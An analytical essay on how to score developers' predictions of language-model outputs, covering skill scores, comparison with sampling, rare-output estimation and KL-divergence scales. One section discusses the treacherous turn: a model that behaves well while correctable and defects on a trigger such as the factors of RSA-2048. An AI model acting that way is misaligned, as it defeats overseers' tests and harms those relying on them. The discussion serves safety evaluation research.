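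Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as evidence of poor understanding. But chance is a weak baseline if the answers are unbalanced. If the model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, someone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual tasks. Developers who scored 85% would beat chance but do worse than that person.

A test could compare developers with a control group of people who know only the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Even the control group could guess that a large recent model will succeed at most tasks, so developers would have to know something more specific to beat it. ALMANACS, a benchmark for explanations of language models, has a similar control in which the predictor receives no explanation.

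A control group would need software to predict next-token distributions. Both groups should have the same tools, such as a public reference model, and the same time to adjust the model's output. If the control group then had a divergence of 0.10 and the developers 0.08, the developers' skill score of 0.20 would measure what their detailed knowledge added. If only the developers had the reference model, the score would mostly measure the value of the tool.

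Chan raises two problems that a control group would not solve. People may be so uniformly bad at predicting models that comparing them reveals little about any one developer. A regulator may also want to punish underestimating a dangerous capability more than overestimating it, but doing so would encourage developers to exaggerate every capability. Chan suggests that the regulator could look for consistent overestimation across several tests, or judge the reasoning behind the predictions as well as their accuracy.

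Chan recommends that companies start by running their own low-stakes experiments, where they can vary the time, information and computing power that predictors receive. These experiments could also show how much a control group's score depends on who is in it. Machine-learning researchers would set a higher standard than civil servants, so a regulator that recruited a new group for every test would compare each developer with a different baseline.

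## The case for comparing predictors at equal computing cost

A control group is a fair comparison only if it has the same tools, time and computing power as the developers. Suppose the developers' program has an average divergence of 0.08 and a baseline has 0.10, but the developers' program does a thousand times as much arithmetic per prompt. The developers' skill score of 0.20 might come from what they know about the model or only from the extra arithmetic.

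A forward pass, which is a single run of the network from prompt to output, produces the whole target distribution. Any predictor with the weights and enough computing power for one forward pass can therefore reach a divergence of zero without knowing anything else about the model.

Turner's test rules this out by forbidding developers to run the model. But it is hard to say which programs count as running it. A program that does the same multiplications in a different order surely does, and one that skips the smallest 1% of them probably does too. If the examiner limits computation instead, they only have to count operations, not decide whether those operations amount to running the model.

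### Sampling as the baseline

The equal-cost criterion makes most sense for averages over many prompts. Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely a model is to begin its answer with a refusal, averaged over the prompts that users send. Anyone with access can run the model on N random prompts and average the results. The expected squared error is

squared error = variance between prompts / N

If the variance is 0.09, an estimate from 100 prompts will typically be off by 0.03 and one from 10,000 prompts by 0.003, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times the computation.

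A predictor passes if its squared error is lower than sampling's for the same amount of computation. This is a skill score with a baseline that improves as the amount of computation grows. For example, a method might use as much computation as 100 forward passes and have a squared error of 0.00009. Sampling would need 1,000 passes to reach the same error, so the method is ten times as efficient, and its skill score against sampling with equal computation is 0.9.

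Predicting an average is much easier than the task Turner proposed. A predictor that gave the exact average target distribution for every prompt would only match climatology and would have no skill at telling prompts apart.

### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has adopted this criterion as a research goal. Its researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues met it for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026).

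A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. Wu and colleagues drew the weights at random from a bell curve. Given the weights of one such network, the task is to estimate its average output when the inputs are also drawn independently from a bell curve.

The average output of a single neuron can be calculated with calculus. A neuron usually applies a fixed function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random draws would typically give an error of about 0.006.

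In a deep network, the inputs to later neurons are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Cumulant propagation summarizes their joint distribution with cumulants, which it updates layer by layer up to some maximum order K. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Matrix multiplication changes the cumulants by a simple rule. For the fixed function, the algorithm uses a series of polynomials and drops the later terms. The first-order cumulants at the last layer are the estimated means, which the algorithm computes without running the network on any input.

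The approximation works best in wide networks, where different neurons are only weakly correlated. With n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When K = 2, the table of covariances has n² entries, and pushing it through a layer takes about n³ operations. A forward pass takes about n² operations per layer, and sampling needs about n² passes to reduce its squared error to 1/n², for a total of about n⁴ operations per layer. Cumulant propagation therefore needs fewer operations by a factor of about n.

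Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function in place of ReLU, and a target error of about 1/n² or less. It covers the average over random networks, so the algorithm could still do badly on a particular one.

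The experiments used ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and did especially well on rare outputs. With two hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With eight, it fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. This weakness in deeper networks is serious because large language models have dozens of layers.

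### The conjecture and trained networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can match or beat any other kind if the person making it knows how training or selection produced the weights. They admit that the conjecture is bold. It would mean, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

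The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains "mechanistic" estimation, which has no formal definition, as deducing an average from the structure of the network rather than assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, so the estimate would stay very close to zero until there was an explanation for the pattern.

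The argument for the conjecture assumes that a deviation too large to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure, which an explanation can describe. Any remaining deviation is chance, and for that the estimator can calculate as many cases directly as a sampler could in the same time.

The cause of a model's outputs may be impossible to find in its finished weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The centre therefore plans to monitor networks during training and record structure as it forms. If this monitoring is necessary, a company could pass an equal-compute test on its own model while an outside examiner with only the weights could not.

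Even passing the test would not mean that a person understood the model. The Alignment Research Center allows explanations to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to use them.

Wu and colleagues did not test trained language models. They used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights. Matching sampling is hard even on tiny trained networks. *AlgZoo*, a post about such networks trained on simple tasks, discusses one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest number in a list, and says that even matching sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough".

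Language models add the problem that no formula describes the prompts people write. Cumulant propagation has to start from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly when the inputs follow a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center would learn the input distribution from examples and use mechanistic methods only to analyze the model, but it has spent little time on the problem. Its list of posts from late September 2026 has no result for a trained language model.

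### Beating sampling without studying the network

The centre has also worked with the competition website AIcrowd to run a public contest on random networks. Entrants wrote programs that estimated average outputs within a fixed number of operations. The programs could use any method, including sampling.

In the first main phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry whose inputs formed a 5-design, a set of points spread so evenly over a sphere that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. The entry also used a faster way of multiplying matrices. Its score, which combines error and computation, was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling, even though it used the same inputs for every network.

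The second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, which should suit cumulant propagation better. 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that an entry tracking third-order cumulants was in about tenth place using a quarter of the computing budget.

So a predictor can beat plain sampling without using any information about the particular network. Murphy's advice to use the most accurate naive method as the baseline applies here too, so an examiner should compare developers' predictions with the best sampling scheme available, including schemes that spread inputs evenly. Wu and colleagues tried one such scheme, and it improved on random inputs by a factor of only 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation's advantage on shallow networks.

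### Errors priced in training compute

Researchers can also express error as an amount of computing. Those who study the inside of language models often replace part of a model with something simpler and measure how much worse it predicts text. They report the change as an increase in loss, which is the model's average logarithmic penalty on real text. An increase of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret, so some researchers ask how large a cut in training compute would have raised the loss by the same amount.

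*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal activity at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 16 million entries. When the approximation replaced the original activity, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the layer's activity to zero. That measure is a skill score with a very weak baseline, because zeroing the layer wrecks the model.

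Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured written explanations in the same unit, which makes their experiment one of the closest to Turner's idea. They replaced one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with a transcoder, a wider layer in which only 32 of 32,768 features are active at a time. The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a version trained on about 25% of the data. They then gave another language model a one-sentence explanation of each feature and had it predict how active the feature would be. When these predictions replaced the real values, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10 to 15% of the data, which was hardly better than setting the layer's output to zero. The percentages are rough because Pythia's loss on the test prompts did not fall steadily during training.

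Training compute is a very sensitive measure of error when the error is small. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their decomposed model, with all its parts switched on, had a loss of 2.72 nats against the original's 2.71, which is equivalent to training with about 82% of the original's compute. When they switched off supposedly unimportant parts at random, the loss rose to 2.84, equivalent to only 27%.

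To convert a loss into compute, researchers need a curve of loss against compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fits

L = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute could remove, and b is negative. Solving for C gives the compute that corresponds to any loss above c:

C = ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

Suppose b is −0.15, c is 2.0 and a fully trained model has a loss of 2.70. A replacement that raises the loss to 2.80 is equivalent to training with 41% of the compute. For a stronger model on the same curve with a loss of 2.35, the same increase of 0.1 is equivalent to training with 19% of its compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) favors compute over raw loss because equal gaps in loss can correspond to very unequal gaps in compute.

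Many researchers still use nats to report increases in loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the standard autoencoders increased loss by 0.081 nats for GPT-2 and 0.080 nats for the much stronger Gemma 2 9B. These nearly equal increases could correspond to very different amounts of training compute.

An examiner would have to adapt the unit before using it in the proposed test, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how closely it matches the target model. Suppose the target gives two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a predictor gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and each occurs half the time in real text. Both have the same loss, so the predictor would get credit for 100% of the compute, even though its KL divergence from the target is 0.081. The examiner could instead measure the KL divergence of each saved checkpoint from the finished model,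 and report which checkpoint diverges from it about as much as the developers' predictions do.

### What equal cost should count

Even counting operations is harder than it sounds. Wu and colleagues note that a small share of the operations in their own programs takes up most of the running time. In the contest, AIcrowd at first used running time to account for code whose operations were not counted. By the second phase, such code was prohibited, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warned that entrants could cheat by altering the operation counter's records in memory.

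Stored data can replace computation. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) compared models' exam results with and without access to their training data. On science and mathematics questions, models without access needed about six times as much training compute, on average, to do as well. On humanities questions, they needed two and a half times as much. An examiner who counts only computation during the test would miss the advantage a predictor gets from a large store of data.

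In the extreme case, the stored data contain the answers. The Alignment Research Center found this flaw in its first statement of the conjecture, where an explanation could state the average that the estimator was supposed to work out. The revised version requires estimates for contexts chosen at random from a set too large for an explanation to list. In Turner's test, fresh prompts also prevent the answers from being stored in advance.

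The revised conjecture also requires that, up to constant factors, the estimator take no longer than sampling and the explanation be no longer than the weights. It doesn't limit how long finding the explanation may take, but a variant requires that this take no longer than training the network did. All these limits are too loose for predicting single prompts, because a copy of the model is exactly as long as the weights and gives a perfect answer in one forward pass.

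The computing limit for single prompts therefore has to be well below one forward pass of the target model. An examiner might allow 1% of the operations in a forward pass. The baseline could then be a model with about 1% of the target's parameters, trained to imitate the target. Developers who beat that baseline would have found a better way to approximate the target's computation than ordinary training finds.

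Training such a helper also takes computation, which matters less the more often people use the helper. If training takes as much arithmetic as 10 million forward passes of the target, that adds 50,000 passes per prompt in a test of 200 prompts, but only a hundredth of a pass per prompt over a billion prompts. It seems best to set separate computing budgets for preparation and prediction, so that a company cannot use a lot of computation to build an imitation model and count only the small amount used in the final step. Turner's rule on helper AIs would still apply, since staying within a budget does not show that anyone understands the helper.

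Human time is the hardest input to include because there is no natural way to convert hours of work into an amount of computation. An examiner could convert both to money. If the developers spent 500 hours studying the model at $100 an hour, a rival team would get $50,000 to train the best imitation it could. But as computing gets cheaper, $50,000 buys a stronger imitation every year, so developers could fail a test that they would once have passed with the same knowledge of the same model.

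## The case that no average score is enough

A tolerance, a skill score and an equal-cost comparison all use a developer's average score across prompts. Hubinger objects that the behaviour people most need to predict may never appear on any prompt an examiner can write. In that case, even a perfect average would provide no evidence about that behaviour.

### Cases that nobody can test

Hubinger made this argument in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), a few months before Turner's post. The main worry is a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well while people can still correct it and turns against them once it can succeed. Examiners can't safely give a model a real chance to succeed, so they have to test other behaviour. Hubinger sees no clear reason why skill at predicting that other behaviour would carry over to predicting a treacherous turn, since developers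 might gain the skill by studying web text or training a similar model.

The standard illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can multiply the primes instantly, but when Hubinger wrote, nobody knew how to recover them from the product. A model could behave well unless its prompt contains the two primes. It could check them by multiplying, but testers could not write the prompt. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out that such a model would eventually behave badly if someone published the primes after its release. The primes stand for any evidence that testers cannot fake but the model may one day encounter.

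Developers who had never noticed this rule could still predict the model exactly on every prompt in the test. Their KL divergence would be zero and their skill score would be 1.

In the comments on Turner's post, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Hubinger gave a version without the primes. In it, a superintelligent model has its own goal and imitates web text only because that serves the goal. Developers can predict its outputs by assuming it predicts web text almost perfectly. This fails as soon as the model sees a good chance to act against them, because they have only learned to predict it on the kind of text they can sample.

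Turner replied that such models may exist among the possible settings of a network's parameters, but it was not obvious that training would produce one. Turner expected developers to predict a series of gradually larger models, at several points in the training of each, rather than start with a superintelligence. Hubinger answered that a guess about which models are realistic is not a strong enough reason to call a model safe. Turner agreed, and this exchange led to the edit that withdrew the claim of sufficiency. They still disagreed about how much a pass would reveal.

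Turner also suggested asking developers to predict what the model will do after someone edits its internal activity, for example by switching off part of a layer. Knowing web text would not be enough to do this. An edit might also expose a hidden rule. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests that it should be easy to change "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad" into "do bad". But such edits could also make a harmless model look dangerous, for instance one that contains a circuit for predicting a hostile opponent.

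### How little a rare output adds

The objection holds even without deception. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier post by Hubinger, uses the researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between requiring a model to perform well on average and requiring it to always behave acceptably. An average score is poorly suited to checking the second requirement.

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million after some prompt, and the developers predict one in ten million. This error adds about 0.0000014 nats to the KL divergence. A tolerance of 0.01 nats is about 7,000 times larger. Even a prediction of one in a trillion would add only 0.000013 nats. But if the model faced similar prompts a billion times a day, it would produce the token about a thousand times a day, not the hundred the developers predicted.

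The examiner can see this error, because the token's probability is part of p. An error on a rare prompt is harder to detect. If the model does something completely unexpected on one prompt in a million, a test of 200 random prompts has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including such a prompt.

### A score for small probabilities

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center needed a score that takes rare events seriously. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which engineers had developed for speech signals:

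Itakura–Saito loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Here p is the true probability of one event and q is the estimate. The loss depends only on their ratio, so a tenfold error gives the same loss whether the event's probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The table compares this loss with other scores for a true probability of one in a million.

| Score | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
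|---|---|---|
| Brier divergence | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| KL divergence | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Squared difference of logarithms | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |

KL divergence penalises the overestimate nearly five times as much as the underestimate, because an overestimate takes more probability away from the other tokens. For rare events, KL divergence is almost exactly p times the Itakura–Saito loss with p and q exchanged. A regulator who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms would want a loss that penalises underestimates more, as the Itakura–Saito loss does.

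The Itakura–Saito loss is also proper. Suppose a predictor thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Reporting the mean, about one in 200,000, minimises the expected loss. Under the squared difference of logarithms, the best report is instead the geometric mean, one in ten million, which is fifty times lower.

An examiner who can read p could apply the loss to a short published list of tokens, such as those that usually begin a dangerous answer. Applying it to the whole vocabulary would be a mistake, because tens of thousands of obscure tokens would each count as much as the important ones.

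### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton studied transformer language models with one, two or four layers. They generated eight types of random input, such as strings of Python code or English words, drawing each token independently. The task was to estimate how often a particular token was the model's most probable next token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and found the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

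Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, sampled those inputs more often, then reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling. One method changed the frequency of each input token separately. The other changed tokens one at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that made the target more likely.

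The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each sample's activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, but these are realistic only if the two parts are independent. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token.

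The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Wu and Hilton use the best constant guess to represent the performance of ordinary sampling. Against that baseline, the best method's skill score was between 0.36 and 0.45, but the errors were still large. An estimator would get a loss of 1.48 if it underestimated every probability by a factor of 3.8, or overestimated every one by a factor of 11.

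Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event, so it would fail on the RSA-2048 model. Wu and Hilton give a similar example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. This is why they remain interested in methods that use a model's internals, although importance sampling performed better in their experiments.

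*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes how such a method might catch a treacherous turn. In his example, a model misbehaves once it infers from newspaper articles that the year is 2032. Testers cannot forge a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomise the president's name and other details so that a tiny share of the forgeries might trigger the misbehaviour. An estimator could then detect, for example, that three neurons respond to three details and that the model misbehaves if all three fire, without having to find a forgery that works. No method can yet do this for a realistic language model.

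### Later work

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives when its search fails. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Their alternative is

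loss = ∫ |t − p| (t + ε)^(−α) dt

where t runs over the values between the estimate and the truth. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets the asymmetry. Without ε, an α of 0 gives squared error and an α of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high cost the same.

The choice of α changed which method scored best. Parulekar and Liu tested a new method on Wu and Hilton's models. It splits an event with a probability of one in a million into a chain of more likely steps, such as six with a probability of one in ten each. With α at 1.5, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate, and this loss penalizes overestimates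 only lightly.

Even 4.3 billion runs were barely enough to score the rarest events. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48%.

Other researchers study whole answers rather than single tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats an answer as a path that the model builds one token at a time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the prompt and looks for rare answers to it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its answers and devote more of their computation to the partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, with both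 small and modern large models.

These methods require running the target model, so developers could not use them in Turner's test. They would be more useful to the examiner, who needs to know how often a rare answer occurs before scoring predictions of it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why it is a bad idea to emphasise dangerous behaviour by waiting until a model does something dangerous and then checking whether its developers had predicted it.

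They simulated outcomes that were part signal and part noise. A perfect forecaster knew the signal, and a long-run forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, a very large error when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Their average logarithmic penalties were:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
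|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only the extreme outcomes count. Lerch and colleagues found similar reversals in forecasts of US growth and inflation. When they counted only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four forecasting models seemed worse at predicting the current quarter than at predicting a year ahead.

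*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) stresses that sorting cases by outcome biases the evaluation even if nobody exaggerates. Honest, well-calibrated forecasters will then seem to have been surprised by extreme events.

Even if the regulator can read the model's whole output distribution p, grading only the prompts that turn out to be dangerous rewards developers for overstating the risk. Suppose the developers think each of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that the model gives a dangerous answer to it with probability 0.9, and that the model practically never gives one to the other prompts. Their honest report is a probability of 0.09 for every prompt. But if the regulator grades only the dangerous prompts, they get the best score by reporting 0.9 for all 100.

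Giving dangerous outcomes extra weight has the same effect. Developers then do best to multiply each probability they believe by the weight of its outcome and rescale the results to sum to one. If they believe a dangerous token has a probability of 0.01, and it counts ten times as much as the others, they do best to report 0.092.

Parulekar and Liu's loss has a related flaw. They multiply it by p^(α−2) to make errors comparable across very different probabilities, and they argue that this cannot reward a false estimate because the weight does not depend on the estimate. That is true for a developer who knows p, but with α at 1.5, one who is unsure whether p is one in 100,000 or one in a billion would do best to report about one in ten million instead of the mean. This distortion disappears only at α = 2, the Itakura–Saito case, where the weight is constant.

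### Weights fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to weight prompts instead of outcomes, as Turner's footnote suggested, and to set the weights before anyone knows what the model will do. Multiplying a prompt's penalty by a fixed number does not change which report is best for that prompt, so the score stays proper.

A test might have 190 routine prompts with a divergence of 0.02 and ten agent prompts with a divergence of 0.50. The plain average is 0.044, which passes at a tolerance of 0.1. If the ten agent prompts get half the weight, the average is 0.26 and the developers fail.

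The examiner must also choose the prompts without looking at the answers. If a team tries 10,000 prompts on the target model and keeps only the 50 that produced dangerous answers, developers who know this should predict a dangerous answer every time. A fair test would draw at random from all 10,000. The examiner may, however, choose prompts based on the developers' predictions, for example by checking every prompt they gave more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. Lerch and colleagues explain that choosing by forecast does not cause the dilemma.

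Another remedy is a weighted proper score, such as the censored likelihood score, that concentrates on a chosen set of outcomes. In the simulation, that score ranked the perfect forecaster first again, with a penalty of 0.16 against 2.21 for the extremist. But when the examiner has only samples and none falls in the chosen set, the forecaster who gave the set the least probability gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecaster from a bad one.

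An examiner who can read p avoids the sampling problem. But underestimating the probability of a one-in-a-million token tenfold still adds only about 0.0000014 nats to the censored version of KL divergence. The examiner would need to either set a separate, tiny tolerance for dangerous tokens or use the Itakura–Saito loss for them.

### Mean, percentile and worst prompt

The examiner could also score each prompt the same way but replace the average across prompts. Suppose the developers' KL divergence is 0.02 on 190 of 200 random prompts, 0.30 on nine and 8 on one.

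| Rule | Result | Passes at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.073 | Yes |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 | Yes |
| 99th percentile | 0.30 | No |
| Worst prompt | 8 | No |

A mean limits how common large errors can be. If the true mean over all the prompts in a pool is 0.073, at most 7.3% of them can have a divergence above 1. But the examiner knows only the mean of a sample, and one unseen prompt with an enormous divergence could make the true mean much higher. Smoothing helps by capping the penalty, but not enough. With the cap of 15.4 from the earlier example, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true mean is no more than 1.3 nats above the mean of 200 prompts, which is far too wide a margin for a tolerance of 0.1.

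An examiner can bound a percentile of the scores without capping the score itself. If the scores on 200 random prompts all stay within a limit, the examiner can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of the prompts in the pool exceed it. Lowering that share to 1% takes 299 prompts. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million, which is feasible for a program but not for a team making predictions by hand.

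The worst score in a random sample of prompts supports a claim about a high percentile of scores in the pool, not about the pool's worst score. Adding prompts to the sample can make its worst score worse but never better, so the rule has to fix the number of prompts. An examiner who searches for bad prompts can prove that the developers' predictions sometimes fail, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that they never do. None of these rules can show that predictions are accurate for prompts outside the pool, such as one that contains the factors of RSA-2048.

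Replacing the mean also changes what developers should report. Suppose, as in an earlier example, they believe the target distribution is (0.9, 0.1) with 60% probability and (0.1, 0.9) with 40% probability. Their honest report of 0.58 for the first token leads to a divergence of 0.25 or 0.51. If a percentile rule requires them to stay below 0.1 on as many prompts as possible, they do better to overstate their confidence and report 0.9, which is exactly right 60% of the time. If only their worst prompt counts, they do better to understate it and report 0.5, which limits the divergence to 0.37 in either case. An examiner who wants honest predictions should grade developers on the mean and use percentiles only to describe where their errors lie.

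## How close reference models already come

A tolerance of 0.1 nats per token may be a severe test, but it would be trivial if another language model, trained by people who had never studied the target model, already came that close. Since 2025, several groups have measured such distances between models, mostly for other reasons, such as checking whether a compressed copy of a model still behaves like the original.

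### One scale for many kinds of change

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared models that differed in seed, size, compression and later training. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The passages averaged 972 bytes, and for each model they computed the log-probability of every whole passage. For two models p and q they then estimated

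KL divergence per passage ≈ ½ × variance, across passages, of log p(x) − log q(x)

where x is a passage. Dividing by the average length gives a figure per byte.

The shortcut works because the variance of log(p/q) is about twice the KL divergence when p and q are close. In the sleeping cat example, half the variance is 0.033 and the true KL divergence is 0.040. The shortcut uses only one number per passage from each model, so it can compare models with different vocabularies.

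Converting a tolerance per byte to a tolerance per token requires the average token length. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports an average of 4.7 bytes per token for the open Pythia models on recent web pages. At that length, 0.1 bits per byte is 0.47 bits, or 0.33 nats, per token. The Pile contains code, which usually has shorter tokens, so the converted figures below are probably a little high.

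| Difference between the two models | Bits per byte | Bits per token | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in training (median) | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Seed (median) | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Size, within the Pythia family (range) | 0.15 to 1.7 | 0.71 to 8.0 | 0.49 to 5.5 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression (median) | 0.44 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
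| Before and after 4-bit compression (median) | 0.49 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Random pair of the same model type (median) | 0.95 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Random pair of any type (median) | 2.2 | 10 | 7.2 |

For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the text itself at about 0.71 bits per byte, or 2.3 nats per token. They took this estimate from the model that predicted the passages best, so the true entropy may be lower. Changing the seed makes a difference about a sixth as large as this estimate.

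The largest figures can't be average next-token divergences. A uniform prediction over 50,000 tokens would diverge by about 8.5 nats from a target with an entropy of 2.3 nats, and two competent models are surely much closer than 7.2 nats. The approximation fails here because it assumes that the models are close, and these models aren't.

### Why compression looks larger than a new seed

The compression in the table is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. An 8-bit copy is the same network with slightly rounded parameters, whereas a sister model starts from different random parameters and is trained on its data in a different order. Oddly, the copy is almost four times as far from the original as the sister is.

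The two figures come from different models, which may explain part of the gap. The seed comparison uses only Pythia with 410 million parameters, while the compression comparison uses 50 of the most downloaded public models.

The estimator may explain more. It treats variation between passages as the sum of unrelated errors on single tokens, but the errors within a passage can all have the same sign. Suppose one model's log-probabilities are 0.05 nats per token higher than the other's on half of the passages and 0.05 lower on the rest. Over a passage of about 207 tokens, the totals differ by about 10 nats in one direction or the other. Half the variance is then 54 nats per passage, or 0.26 nats per token. Consistent differences of 0.12 nats per token would be enough to produce the whole figure for 8-bit compression.

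Kishino and colleagues found that compression shifts models of the same type in nearly the same direction. The shifts of eight Llama 2 models had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.67 for models chosen without regard to type. They conclude that compression changes models in a structured way rather than adding random noise.

Even so, rounding is unlikely to be the main cause. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the rounding steps about 16 times as coarse, yet the estimated divergence rose only from 0.44 to 0.49. Most of the divergence probably comes from something the two compressed versions share.

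Direct measurements of next-token distributions give far smaller figures. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, compressed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to an average of 5.59 bits per parameter and measured a KL divergence of 0.004 nats per token. They counted only the ten most probable tokens at each position, but that can't account for a difference of more than a hundredfold. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports 0.1 to 1 nat for several 3- and 4-bit models. For 8-bit models, the divergence was so small that one common way of calculating it returned zero.

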